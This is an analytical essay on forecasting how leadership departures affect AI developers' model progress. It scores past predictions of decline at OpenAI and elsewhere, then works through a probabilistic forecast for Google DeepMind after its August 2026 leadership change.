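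A company can have strong hiring figures while its AI model fails. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left in the year to August 2025, the best ratio among the big technology companies. Llama 4 failed in the middle of that year, but the figure covered engineers across the whole company, most of whom had nothing to do with Llama. Meta's later hiring of AI researchers may have contributed to Muse Spark about nine months afterward, in April 2026, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

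Total headcount is an even weaker indicator, because much of the growth is outside research. SignalFire (2026) found that 9.2% of staff at six AI laboratories worked in recruiting and human resources, 5.1% in finance and 2.3% in law, all higher shares than at the big technology companies.

Job advertisements are the earliest hiring signal, since a company must decide to expand a team before anyone can join it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of jobs advertised by Anthropic and OpenAI, but not Google. A forecaster could compare the number of research jobs advertised in the three months before and after a leadership change. A sharp fall would suggest that the new leaders had frozen or redirected the work, but a company may also stop advertising because it has filled its vacancies.

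### Computing budgets and quarrels over chips

A company's spending on chips is the earliest visible input to a model. The developer must buy or rent the hardware before it can start a training run, so spending today affects the models it releases a year or more later.

A developer's spending on computing means little unless it is compared with the trend in the rest of the industry. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A developer that only doubles its computing power each year therefore falls to 61% of its former share after one year and 37% after two, so a developer that announces a doubled budget may still be falling behind. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year. That is fast enough to keep up, though spending and computing power grow at different rates when chip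 prices change.

Forecasters have also gone wrong by relying on budgets. Llama 4 disappointed despite Meta's spending, and GPT-4.5 did not surpass o1 despite a bigger pretraining run. Money for training seems to be necessary for progress but not sufficient, so losing it is the strongest signal here. In the past cases, every developer without continued funding from a backer later halted.

Total spending also doesn't show how a company divides its chips between serving users, training the next model and trying out new ideas. Outsiders usually learn about this only after someone loses an internal dispute over it. Tworek's exit is a recent example. He wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model learn new information without forgetting what it already knows. The American Bazaar, citing a Financial Times report, says that OpenAI repeatedly refused him more resources and that the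 dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Tworek told colleagues he was leaving to explore research that is "hard to do at OpenAI".

Tech Newsday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT focus triggers exit of senior-level employees* reports that teams working on images, video and autonomous agents also struggled to get computing power, while OpenAI insisted that basic research remained central to its mission. The Financial Times relied on ten current and former employees, and people who have just lost a dispute over resources may not describe it fairly.

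If the account is right, managers reallocated the chips before Tworek left, and his departure was a late, public sign of a decision they had made months earlier. A forecaster who counted both the reallocation and the departure would therefore count the same evidence twice. Moving chips from experiments to the main product probably helps a developer's scores over the next twelve months, but may hurt them two or three years later if the cancelled experiments would have produced the next big idea. OpenAI's steep improvement in pretraining began in February 2026, the month after Tworek left. This fits a company that had concentrated its resources, but the work behind the improvement must have started long before.

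### When AI systems do the research

Staff losses should matter less if AI systems do more of the work. In July 2026 an OpenAI researcher rated GPT-5.6 above most human interns at AI research, according to The Information. This is one employee's opinion of their employer's product, and it doesn't compare the model with the people whose departures make news.

Two estimates provide some firmer evidence. Pachocki credited automation with a minor share of OpenAI's recent pretraining gains, and METR thought automation probably explained most of Anthropic's acceleration. Neither shows what would have happened if either company had lost a tenth of its researchers.

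A simple model gives a sense of the possible discount. Suppose AI systems contribute a share $s$ of the research effort, and that people and AI systems can partly replace each other. If a fraction $x$ of the researchers leave, output falls to

$$
(1-x)^{1-s}
$$

of its former level. Without AI, losing 20% of researchers costs 20% of output. With $s=0.25$ the loss is 15%, and with $s=0.5$ it is 11%. (These shares are invented.) Even if AI did half the work, the effect of a large exodus would only halve.

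The formula treats all researchers alike, which is a poor description of a laboratory where AI agents run the experiments and a few people choose which to run. Each of those people would direct far more work than a research chief did in 2023, so losing one to a rival could do more harm. It therefore seems reasonable to discount departures of ordinary researchers by perhaps a quarter and not to discount departures of research leaders.

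Automation also changes how to read the other signals. Agents run on chips, so a shortage of computing power, rather than of staff, would now hold back experiments. A developer whose best model falls behind would also have weaker automated researchers, so a small lag could grow. A fall in hiring becomes harder to interpret, because a frontier developer that stops recruiting may be in trouble or may need fewer people. SignalFire finds that twelve large technology companies hire 25% fewer people than in 2019 and about 65% fewer new graduates, while many of them are investing heavily in AI.

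### Ranking the signals

The table lists the most reliable signals first. Its lead times are estimates drawn largely from GPT-4's timetable, and the reliability ratings are judgements based on the few cases available.

| Signal | When it appears, relative to the released model it affects | Reliability | Where it misled or could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will pay for the next training run | Up to a year before | High for a halt, low for a slowdown | Inflection kept releasing models after most of its staff left |
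| Research leaders leave and their team follows | 6 to 18 months before | Moderate | OpenAI sped up after September 2024 |
| A public quarrel over chips | A year or more before, but months after the decision | Low to moderate | OpenAI improved after Tworek left |
| Job advertisements for research posts | A year or more before | Untested | A filled vacancy looks like a hiring freeze |
| Hires per leaver, and leavers' destinations | 6 to 12 months before | Low | Meta's ratio was high in the year Llama 4 failed |
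| Two-year retention rates | One to two years after | Low | OpenAI ranked just above Meta in 2025 |
| Share of an old paper's authors still employed | Several years after | Very low | OpenAI in October 2024 |
| Number of papers published | Six months or more after | Very low | Google DeepMind in 2024 |
| Exits of safety or commercial staff | No regular relation | Very low, except as a clue to future pauses | OpenAI in 2024 |

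## Checking how earlier predictions of decline turned out

People have predicted decline from signals like these since at least November 2023, mostly at OpenAI. Every prediction of a halt or slowdown that can be checked has been wrong. OpenAI did lose its lead for a time, two years after the first prediction that it would, but it had regained first place by September 2026. Almost nobody gave a probability or a deadline, so only the prediction markets' forecasts can be given a Brier score.

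### The weekend without Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and the first predictions of decline appeared that night. In *Firing Sam Altman reorders the AI race*, Albergotti (2023) wrote in Semafor that "the crown is up for grabs". He expected OpenAI to have trouble recruiting staff and raising money, and Anthropic and Google to gain. The Spectator's *Firing Sam Altman has thrown the AI race back open* (2023) made a similar argument, and Foundation Capital's investor post *Is OpenAI the Next Netscape?* also treated decline as a loss of rank, already referring to OpenAI's "diminished status".

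Other commentators expected worse. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Upended overnight, the red-hot generative AI market is suddenly up for grabs* that OpenAI "may cease to exist" if the board did not back down, which would have halted its progress. Interconnects' *OpenAI's shakeup and opportunity for the rest of us* predicted a slowdown, because a brain drain would have "a meaningful impact on their training capabilities". It also expressed doubt that the company's culture would survive an exodus, because half of the staff had joined since April of that year.

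Both of these predictions depended on people leaving, and they didn't leave. Altman was back within days, so neither can be scored. Traders had seen that this might happen. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) reports that the price of his return went from 10% to 55% in a day. Suppose a forecaster gave OpenAI a 30% chance of a halt without Altman and 5% with him. (These numbers are invented.) The overall chance of a halt should then have fallen overnight from

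$$
0.9\times0.30+0.1\times0.05\approx 28\%
$$

to about 16%, without any news about OpenAI's research.

The warnings may also have helped prevent what they warned of. Fortune (2023) credits the threat of a brain drain with ending the dispute, because OpenAI could not risk losing so many people.

The predictions about rank did not depend on Altman staying away. Lazzaro thought the market was open to rivals even if he returned. On the ECI, OpenAI led Anthropic's Claude 2 by 6.6 points when the board dismissed Altman, and its lead over its best rival was 2.9 points by September 2024. Interconnects had correctly predicted that OpenAI would not pull further ahead in the short term, but OpenAI still led after twelve months. Google overtook it with Gemini 3 almost exactly 24 months after the dismissal, so a question asking whether OpenAI would lose its lead would probably have settled as No if it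 closed in the middle of November 2025 and as Yes if it closed at the end of December.

It is hard to give Albergotti much credit for this. He expected harm to fundraising and recruitment, but within a year OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion and more than doubled its staff.

### Gwern on OpenAI's "mojo"

The independent writer Gwern Branwen made a more considered prediction in *Is OpenAI OK?* The core of the essay seems to date from comments he posted on 23 June 2024, nearly six weeks after Sutskever left. He asked whether OpenAI had lost its "mojo" and gave reasons why nobody would notice at first.

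In 2020 OpenAI had far less money than DeepMind, Google Brain or Meta's laboratory. Gwern thought it won because a handful of people, including Alec Radford, Sutskever and Dario Amodei, had the judgment to pursue larger models just as they began to work. Most of those people had left by 2024. By then, he argued, any rich company could copy the method, and OpenAI could also keep following it for years, with rising revenue, until it missed the next big idea. He also thought that driving out safety researchers would hurt OpenAI, because their work on training models with human feedback had made ChatGPT useful.

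He concluded that in this case "OA will just slow down" and "increasingly forfeit its lead", which would pass elsewhere "irreversibly". He also thought OpenAI might be fine and continue to outpace everyone, and he saw few possibilities in between. He gave no probability or deadline, and because he expected the damage to start long before it showed, a good year for OpenAI could not refute his prediction.

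The slowdown can still be checked at fixed dates, and it had not happened either one or two years after Sutskever left. OpenAI's best ECI score rose much faster in the first year than it had before he left. By June 2026 it was at least 152, the approximate score of a model OpenAI had released the previous December. It had therefore gained about 12 points a year over the two years, more than twice its earlier trend. Gwern had wondered whether OpenAI had enough ideas for a GPT-6, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI score when it came out in September 2026.

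The next big idea came from OpenAI, which released o1, its first reasoning model, less than three months after Gwern's comments. This is still consistent with his account, because Sutskever had worked on o1. Gwern had also singled out Q\*, a rumoured OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning, as possibly great, and complained that the company had got rid of people responsible for it.

Whether OpenAI lost rank depends heavily on the start date. OpenAI led by 1.7 points when Sutskever left on 14 May 2024, but Google went 4.0 points ahead with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch AI dates to ten days later. At the end of December 2025, OpenAI was 2.0 points behind Google. It had therefore lost its lead since Sutskever's exit, slipping 3.7 points relative to Google, but had halved its deficit since the day Gwern posted his comments. OpenAI was back in front by September 2026, so the loss was not irreversible.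 But Anthropic had drawn level by November, and a supporter of Gwern could fairly reply that OpenAI's lead is no longer what it was in 2023.

OpenAI's perplexity figures are better evidence for his view. He suspected that the magic had worn off after GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the figures, which OpenAI published four years later, show that its pretraining barely improved between that month and early 2026. He seems to have noticed a real slowdown, but it began long before the departures he blamed and ended under the people who had stayed.

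When Murati announced in September 2024 that she was leaving, Gwern wrote that he saw no need to revise his June comments. He called her "competent but not critical" and a smaller loss than Sutskever, though he expected her exit to hurt morale. He wrote this before he heard that McGrew and Zoph were also leaving. His comment amounts to a prediction of no change, and it did well, since OpenAI's gain over the next twelve months was far above its earlier trend.

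### The exodus of 2024 and the raids of 2025

The reports that followed Murati's exit were gloomier. In early October 2024, Russell and Bergman wrote in Business Insider (*OpenAI's rivals are on the prowl after an exodus of high-level executives*) that the exits "could shake people's convictions" about OpenAI's ability to stay ahead of Google and Anthropic. They had spoken to half a dozen recruiters and technology investors. Two of the investors they quoted, Tim Tully and Matt Murphy, were partners at Menlo Ventures, which had invested in Anthropic, and both described how attractive Anthropic had become. Recruiters also had a financial interest in departures, since they earn money when people change jobs.

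The claim is nearly impossible to refute because of the word "could", but it plainly concerns loss of rank. OpenAI still led after 12 months, trailed Google after 15 and led again after 24. Part of the prediction came true, because Anthropic had already hired Jan Leike and two OpenAI co-founders, John Schulman and Durk Kingma, and from September 2025 it gained points faster than OpenAI. Those hires may not have contributed much, though, since METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems doing research.

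The reports also treated the exits as permanent, but some were not. Zoph, one of the three whose departure prompted them, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. In August, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) covered a report in The Information that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Murati's Thinking Machines, was also going back to OpenAI. A forecaster who lowers an estimate when someone leaves should raise it again when that person returns.

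The next wave of predictions came in the summer of 2025, when Meta recruited up to ten OpenAI researchers. On 1 July, Romero (2025) argued in *OpenAI Is in Trouble (For Real This Time)* that losing ten of more than 3,000 people would not kill OpenAI, since the departures of 2024 had not. But he also predicted that if Altman now always got his way, because those who might contradict him had left or were afraid to speak up, OpenAI faced "a long, slow descent into irrelevance", in innovation if not in revenue.

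The first prediction was right. The second depends on a condition that no outsider can check, but the outcome so far does not support the prediction. OpenAI gained about 15 points between o3, its best model on the day Romero published, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July 2026. Its earlier trend was 10.5 points a year. The prediction's 24-month period ends in July 2027.

Romero also pointed out that OpenAI had been in trouble every year for six years and had emerged stronger each time. With the method used earlier for halts, no failures in six gives an estimated 1 in 8 chance of failure the next time. That estimate is too low, because only three of the six troubles involved leaders leaving and because people don't write such lists about companies that failed early.

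Manheim argues in *How OpenAI* that Altman's decisions squandered OpenAI's lead and then drove out senior people, including Sutskever and Murati. If he is right, their departures were a result of the decline and could not have predicted it.

### Qwen, xAI and the people who expected no change

Junyang Lin's exit from Alibaba's Qwen team in March 2026 prompted worries more than forecasts. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, Willison (2026) hoped that Qwen 3.5 would not be the team's "swan song". Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8 five months later, so it almost certainly was not. Recode China AI phrased its worry as a question in *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* VentureBeat reported fears that Qwen would retreat into a "walled garden", but that is about whether outsiders can download the models, and Qwen could become fully closed without slowing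 down.

Lin himself took the opposite view. Willison quotes a Chinese report that Lin told his former colleagues to "continue as originally planned, no problem". Their releases did continue as planned.

The claims about xAI are harder to pin down. Small (2026), in *Half of Elon Musk's xAI Founding Team Has Now Left the Company*, called the combined effect of the exits "alarming" but warned only of what might follow if xAI's Grok models fell behind. A month later, Fortune (2026) counted nine of Musk's eleven co-founders gone and reported that the loss of talent had stalled the company's biggest AI project. That is a report on the current state of one project, not a forecast about xAI's best model. Musk had played down the exits in February, saying, "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader", according to Futurism. By March he wrote that xAI had not been built right the first time and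 was being rebuilt from its foundations. Any twelve-month question based on these exits can't be resolved until early 2027.

People who predict no change often have a stake in it. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, insisted that nothing had changed at OpenAI, according to Lazzaro, who thought that everything had. Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion in the company. Nadella turned out to be closer to the truth about the models, but he would have said the same if OpenAI had been collapsing.

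The table shows how the clearest predictions turned out, judged by the rules for halt, slowdown and loss of rank. "Void" means the prediction's condition was never met.

| Date | Prediction | What it meant | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Albergotti: "the crown is up for grabs" | Loss of rank | No | Borderline, as Google took the lead that month |
| 21 November 2023 | Lazzaro: OpenAI "may cease to exist" | Halt, if the board held out | Void | Void |
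| November 2023 | Interconnects: "a meaningful impact on their training capabilities" | Slowdown after an exodus | Void | Void |
| June 2024 | Gwern: "OA will just slow down" | Slowdown | No | No |
| June 2024 | Gwern: "increasingly forfeit its lead" | Loss of rank | No | Unclear: behind in December 2025, ahead in September 2026 |
| September 2024 | Gwern on Murati: "competent but not critical" | No change | Correct | Correct |
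| October 2024 | Russell and Bergman: exits "could shake people's convictions" | Loss of rank | No | No, but Yes after 15 months |
| July 2025 | Romero: "a long, slow descent into irrelevance" | Slowdown, if Altman always gets his way | No | Due in July 2027 |
| March 2026 | Willison: a possible "swan song" for Qwen | Halt | Almost certainly No | Almost certainly No |

Seven of the nine rows are predictions of decline at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. The same few releases decided most of them, so they are closer to one test than to seven independent ones.

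### What the markets expected

Prediction markets supply the missing probabilities, but hardly any covered the effect of a departure. The markets that Astral Codex Ten surveyed after Altman's return were about whether Sutskever would stay, who would join the board and whether OpenAI would merge with another laboratory, not whether OpenAI's models would keep improving.

The closest match to such a prediction is a pair of play-money questions. One was Manifold's *Will there be an AI language model that strongly surpasses ChatGPT*, where traders bet on whether a rival would do so before the end of 2024. In about July 2024, soon after Sutskever left OpenAI, one trader's bet moved the price from 38% to 37%. The question resolved as No. Google and OpenAI had tied on Chatbot Arena, and the question's creator gave the win to OpenAI because ChatGPT was more popular.

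The same creator asked the question again on Manifold for the end of 2025, explaining that popularity would now only break ties. The price was 72% in the middle of December, and the question settled as Yes after GPT-5.2 failed to reach the top of the leaderboard. Google led OpenAI by 2.0 points on the ECI at the time, less than two months of progress at OpenAI's usual pace, so "strongly" overstated the gap. Other markets had different winners. Accrue lists Google as the winner of the market on the top model at the end of December 2025 and OpenAI as the winner of the one on coding.

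Another market, on which company would have the best AI at the end of 2025, shows how far opinion moved in a year. Each date is the latest on which the price could have applied.

| Market and date | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, before mid-January 2025 | 39% | 21% |
| Polymarket, a week into January 2025 | 33% | 36% |
| Manifold, 17 January 2025 | 60% | 16% |
| Manifold, 3 April 2025 | 25% | 34% |
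| Manifold, 24 May 2025 | 24% | 47% |
| Manifold, 9 July 2025 | 19% | 52% |
| Manifold, mid-December 2025 | 12% | 82% |

OpenAI's price more than halved between January and April, though none of the leadership changes counted earlier took place in those months. One trader that spring thought a single very good release had made Google overpriced. Traders seem to have followed releases much more than personnel, which is sensible over a few months but makes the prices a poor guide to the effects of a leader's departure.

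The Polymarket row comes from Manifold (2025), which quoted it when setting up a similar question. Polymarket's traders, who bet real money, thought the two companies were about even at a time when Manifold's traders may still have thought OpenAI was far ahead.

### One Brier score

Two of Manifold's prices come from at least five months before the deadline, which makes them fair tests. Both can be read as the chance that a rival would take OpenAI's place. In about July 2024 that chance was 37%, and it did not happen. In January 2025 the market gave OpenAI 60%, so the chance that it would not be first was 40%, and Google finished first. The market's Brier score is

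$$
\frac{(0.37-0)^2+(0.40-1)^2}{2}=\frac{0.137+0.360}{2}\approx 0.25
$$

A forecaster who always says "no change", and so gives 0% both times, is exactly right once and completely wrong once:

$$
\frac{(0-0)^2+(0-1)^2}{2}=0.50
$$

The market did better, but only matched someone who answered 50% to every question. Using Polymarket's January price for the second question, which implied a 67% chance that OpenAI would not be first, improves the average to 0.12.

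The comparison is rough, despite the decimals in the scores. It covers only two questions, and "strongly surpassed" is a stricter test than losing first place. The meaning of "no change" in January 2025 is also unclear, because Google and OpenAI were then tied on the leaderboard. If it meant an even chance for each, the no-change forecaster scores 0 and 0.25, an average of 0.125, which matches the real-money traders' score.

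A forecaster who always predicted that nothing would change would have a perfect score of 0 on slowdowns after OpenAI's two exits in 2024. Giving each a 60% chance of a slowdown would have scored 0.36, and using the 20% base rate would have scored 0.04. The same forecaster does worse on halts. Three of the six past leadership changes were followed by a halt, so always predicting "no halt" scores 0.50, while always giving a 50% chance scores 0.25. Predicting no change looks accurate mainly because the famous predictions were about OpenAI, and none of the predictions in the table concerns the three companies that halted.

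### The predictions nobody kept

A forecaster who collects old predictions from memory or by searching for famous names will find too many confident ones. People remember predictions that were striking or that later looked brilliant or foolish, and few go back to an article that said a departure probably didn't matter.

Writers also edit their work after publishing it. Gwern's essay now mentions events as late as July 2025, and only some of the additions are dated, so a reader may mistake hindsight for foresight. Other predictions are available only to subscribers. In *Three Interesting Predictions on How the OpenAI Crisis Will Impact the Future*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge in November 2023, Romero warned everyone that their projections for 2024 were obsolete, but he kept the three predictions for subscribers. The warning alone can't be scored because it doesn't include a direction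 in which to revise the projections.

Nobody appears to have compiled a systematic dataset of predictions about leadership changes at AI developers. The closest substitute is All-In Predictions, a fan-style tracker that logs forecasts made on a single podcast and assesses them against later events. In December 2023, Friedberg, one of the hosts, predicted that OpenAI's crisis was far from over. The tracker lists the later investigation and Altman's return to the board in March 2024 as evidence. That prediction was about who would govern OpenAI, so its outcome didn't depend on whether the company's models improved.

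## A worked forecast: Google DeepMind after August 2026

Few people who predicted decline at OpenAI gave a probability or a deadline. Google DeepMind's change of leadership on 5 August 2026 is a good case for giving both, because part of the result is already known. On the evidence available that day, a reasonable forecast for the next twelve months was a 5% chance of a halt, a 21% chance of a slowdown and a 26% chance of a loss of rank. Within two months, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had ruled out a halt. By December 2026, the chance of a slowdown had fallen to about 3% and the chance of a loss of rank to about 16%. But Google had begun work on its new models before the change, so they are weak evidence of how the laboratory will do under its new head.

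### What people knew on 5 August

Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He kept running Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over as senior vice-president, reporting to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent company Alphabet. Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, which Hassabis would continue to advise. Pichai announced the changes in a memo that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) and that Free Press Journal reproduced in *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*.

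Jeff Dean left the same day after 27 years at Google to run Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (a company with a legal duty to pursue a public purpose as well as profit). It aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Three other Google veterans, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, co-founded it. Alphabet invested in the new company and agreed to supply its computing power. Two other well-known researchers had left in June. Noam Shazeer joined OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, joined Anthropic.

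Losing Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer mattered most for the models. All three had been technical leads of Gemini, and they left within about two months of one another.

Google's next flagship model was also late. Nolan calls it Gemini 3.5 Pro and says it is months behind a June target. Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset* calls it Gemini 4, citing Reuters, and Hassabis used that name in his note to staff. Alphabet's shares fell as much as 5.5% during the day and closed about 4% lower.

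The trouble shows up clearly in Google's best scores on the ECI.

| Period | Google's best score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 132.3 → 144.6 | 14.5 |
| March to November 2025 | 144.6 → 154.0 | 14.7 |
| November 2025 to 5 August 2026 | 154.0 → 156 | 2.8 |

These scores come from several editions of Epoch AI's table, so each rate could be off by a point or two, but that is far too little to explain the drop. Google's progress had almost stopped nine months before Hassabis changed jobs. Google led the field in late 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro. By July 2026, its best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161, according to figures collected by the forecasting site FutureSearch. This gap was substantial, because a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index.

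### Two readings of the change

The pessimistic reading is that Google lost the people who knew how to build Gemini. A company that loses one of three technical leads can replace them with one of the other two, but Google had to replace all three at about the same time. Two of the people who left in June and August went straight to Google's closest rivals. The flagship's delay also suggests something was already wrong, and people who leave a struggling project often know more about its prospects than outsiders do.

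The optimistic reading is that Google ended a confusing arrangement. In June 2025 Pichai had made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, reporting to Pichai, but kept him as chief technology officer under Hassabis. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* that Kavukcuoglu would move from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The new post put one person, in the same place as Pichai, in charge of research, models and the main product. Pichai also wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on work outside the company. If so, the memo may have recognised a division of labour that already existed.

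The two readings can describe the same tradeoff. Hindustan Times relays a Reuters report that some people who had worked with Hassabis felt he put science ahead of near-term revenue. Dean told the *New York Times* that a company that wasn't publicly traded could make choices that weren't purely in its financial interest. Putting its main product first may help a laboratory decide faster but also drive scientists away. Over twelve months the faster decisions would probably matter more, because the harm from abandoning research takes longer to appear.

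### The three questions

When several leaders leave at different times, the forecaster starts the question once three people on a fixed list have gone. A sensible list of those who directed Google's main models would be Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu, Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer. Shazeer left in June and the third exit came on 5 August, so that is the start date. The earlier trend should end before Shazeer left, but this makes no difference, because Google's best score was the same in June as in August. Its trend over 24 months was

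$$
G=\frac{156-132.3}{2}\approx 11.9\ \text{points a year},\qquad 0.75\,G\approx 8.9
$$

With those figures, the questions become:

1. *Halt:* Will Google reach 5 August 2027 without releasing a model that scores at least 157?
2. *Slowdown:* Will its best score on that day be at least 157 but below 165?
3. *Loss of rank:* Will it trail the best rival model on that day by at least 8 points?

The last threshold is 8 points, the July gap of 5 plus 3. It rises to 9 if the best rival on the start date was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about 162 in a later table. All three thresholds will change if Epoch AI revises the old scores, because every number comes from the table published at settlement. Settlement will be by 4 October 2027, which allows 60 days for late scores.

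Epoch AI scores a model only when it has results on at least four benchmarks. A model that Google gives to a few selected customers might therefore not have a score when the question closes.

### From the base rate to a forecast

Three of the six past leadership changes ended in a halt, which is even odds. Google's money and chips stayed, and the same six cases give a rough likelihood ratio for that. None of the three developers that halted had a backer still paying, and all three that carried on did. Adding one imaginary case of each kind, as in the base rate estimate, gives

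$$
\frac{P(\text{backer paying}\mid\text{halt})}{P(\text{backer paying}\mid\text{no halt})}=\frac{(0+1)/(3+2)}{(3+1)/(3+2)}=\frac{0.2}{0.8}=0.25
$$

Odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 4, or 20%, the same as the estimate from developers that signed no licence-and-hire deal. Starting from that estimate and then lowering it because Google is rich would count Google's wealth twice.

The same calculation applies to loss of rank, which occurred at the same three companies. Among developers that carried on, the base rate for a slowdown is 20%. All of those developers had a backer, so having one gets a ratio of 1 in the slowdown forecast.

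The other ratios in the table are judgements, because no dataset exists from which to estimate them. Each cell gives the likelihood ratio, then the probability after applying it.

| Evidence on 5 August | Halt | Slowdown, if no halt | Loss of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Money and chips stayed | 0.25 → 20% | 1 → 20% | 0.25 → 20% |
| Weak results, flagship late | 0.2 → 5% | 0.7 → 15% | 0.8 → 17% |
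| Successor already ran the work | 0.7 → 3% | 0.8 → 12% | 0.9 → 15% |
| Number of senior exits | 1.5 → 5% | 2 → 22% | 2 → 26% |

Although a late flagship is a bad sign about a developer, it makes a halt much less likely, because the late model usually beats the developer's previous best. Google also had a small, cheap model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, only one point below its flagship. Perhaps 10% of developers about to halt would be in that position, compared with 50% of others, which gives the likelihood ratio of 0.2.

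The late flagship makes a slowdown less likely because its gain would fall inside the twelve months. A weak spell also tends to be followed by a better one, through regression to the mean. But part of Google's weakness might have had a lasting cause, so the ratio is 0.7 rather than lower. The ratio for loss of rank is closer to 1 because the best score from any developer was rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. If Google kept to its own trend of 11.9 points a year, it would fall about 2 points further behind the frontier each year, even without any new problem.

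Kavukcuoglu had been chief technology officer throughout Gemini's best period, which lowers all three probabilities. The probability of losing rank falls least, because rivals could still overtake DeepMind under a good successor.

The departures are the strongest evidence for a slowdown. Six senior people, three of them technical leads, left in about two months. Departures like these might precede half of all slowdowns and a quarter of ordinary years, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. The ratio is lower for a halt, because the developers that halted lost most of their researchers, while Google lost a handful of people from a large staff.

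A slowdown requires that Google doesn't halt, so the overall probability of a slowdown is 95% of 22%, or 21%. That is close to the 24% chance that a developer with an ordinary record would fall short if its leaders didn't matter, so the adjustments almost cancel out.

The ratio for the exits is the least certain. A ratio of 1, meaning that the departures carry no information, lowers the chance of a slowdown to 12% and the chance of a loss of rank to 15%. A ratio of 3 raises them to 30% and 35%. Counting both the exits and the flagship's delay may also count some of the same evidence twice, because Shazeer may have left partly because the flagship was going badly. The fall in Alphabet's shares gets no ratio of its own because investors were reacting to the same exits and delay.

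### Updating through the autumn

The next table continues from the August forecast. Each cell again gives a likelihood ratio, which is a judgement, and the resulting probability. The slowdown column now allows for the chance of a halt.

| Date and evidence | Halt | Slowdown | Loss of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August: forecast at the start | 5% | 21% | 26% |
| Early September: Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 0.6 → 3% | 1.2 → 24% | 2 → 42% |
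| 30 September to 23 October: Gemini 4 Argon | Settled as No | 0.2 → 6% | 0.4 → 22% |
| 28 October: Gemini 4 Carbon | | 0.5 → 3% | 0.6 → 15% |
| November: Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon, and rivals' new flagships | | 1 → 3% | 1.1 → 16% |

**2 September.** Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, another small model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it a score of 157, one point above the July score for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is exactly the gain needed to rule out a halt, but the two scores come from different tables, and a revision of half a point could reverse that result. A careful forecaster would have lowered their estimate of the chance of a halt without treating the question as settled.

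OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day. Astra scored 169 in Epoch AI's October table, which put Google 12 points behind. If the rank question had closed in mid-September, it would almost certainly have resolved as Yes, in the pessimists' favor.

On 30 September, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners, and on 13 October it released the model to the public. By 23 October Epoch AI had scored Argon at 166, tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 3 points behind the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart called this Google's closest approach to the frontier since February. The halt question resolved as No, because even a generous revision of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score would leave a gain of several points.

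Argon also brought Google back to roughly its old trend. At 11.9 points a year, a developer that scored 156 in February would have reached about 163 by the end of September. Argon scored 166, but Epoch AI had raised the scores of other recent models by 2 or 3 points between its September and October tables, so much of the difference may come from that revision.

The chance of a slowdown fell to 6% because Google would have to gain almost nothing over the following ten months for the answer to be Yes. Assessments outside the index were mixed. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz judged the model a substantial advance for Google, but not enough to make him switch from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

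On **28 October**, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presents as the company's strongest model. Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, scored it at 59 on its intelligence index, 9 points above Argon and ahead of every other model (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The model ranked first on four of the index's nine tests and second on a separate index for coding agents, an area where Google had usually done badly. Only selected users had it at first. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google gave it to cyber defenders first and describes it as a comeback after a year of irregular releases.

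Epoch AI's October scores predate Carbon, so a forecaster has to convert from one index to the other. Four models have scores on both.

| Model | Artificial Analysis, October | ECI, October |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 169 |

The two weaker models average 49.5 and the two stronger ones 57.5, a difference of 8 points that corresponds to 3 points on the ECI. Carbon's 59 therefore converts to

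$$
166+\frac{3}{8}\,(59-49.5)\approx 169.6
$$

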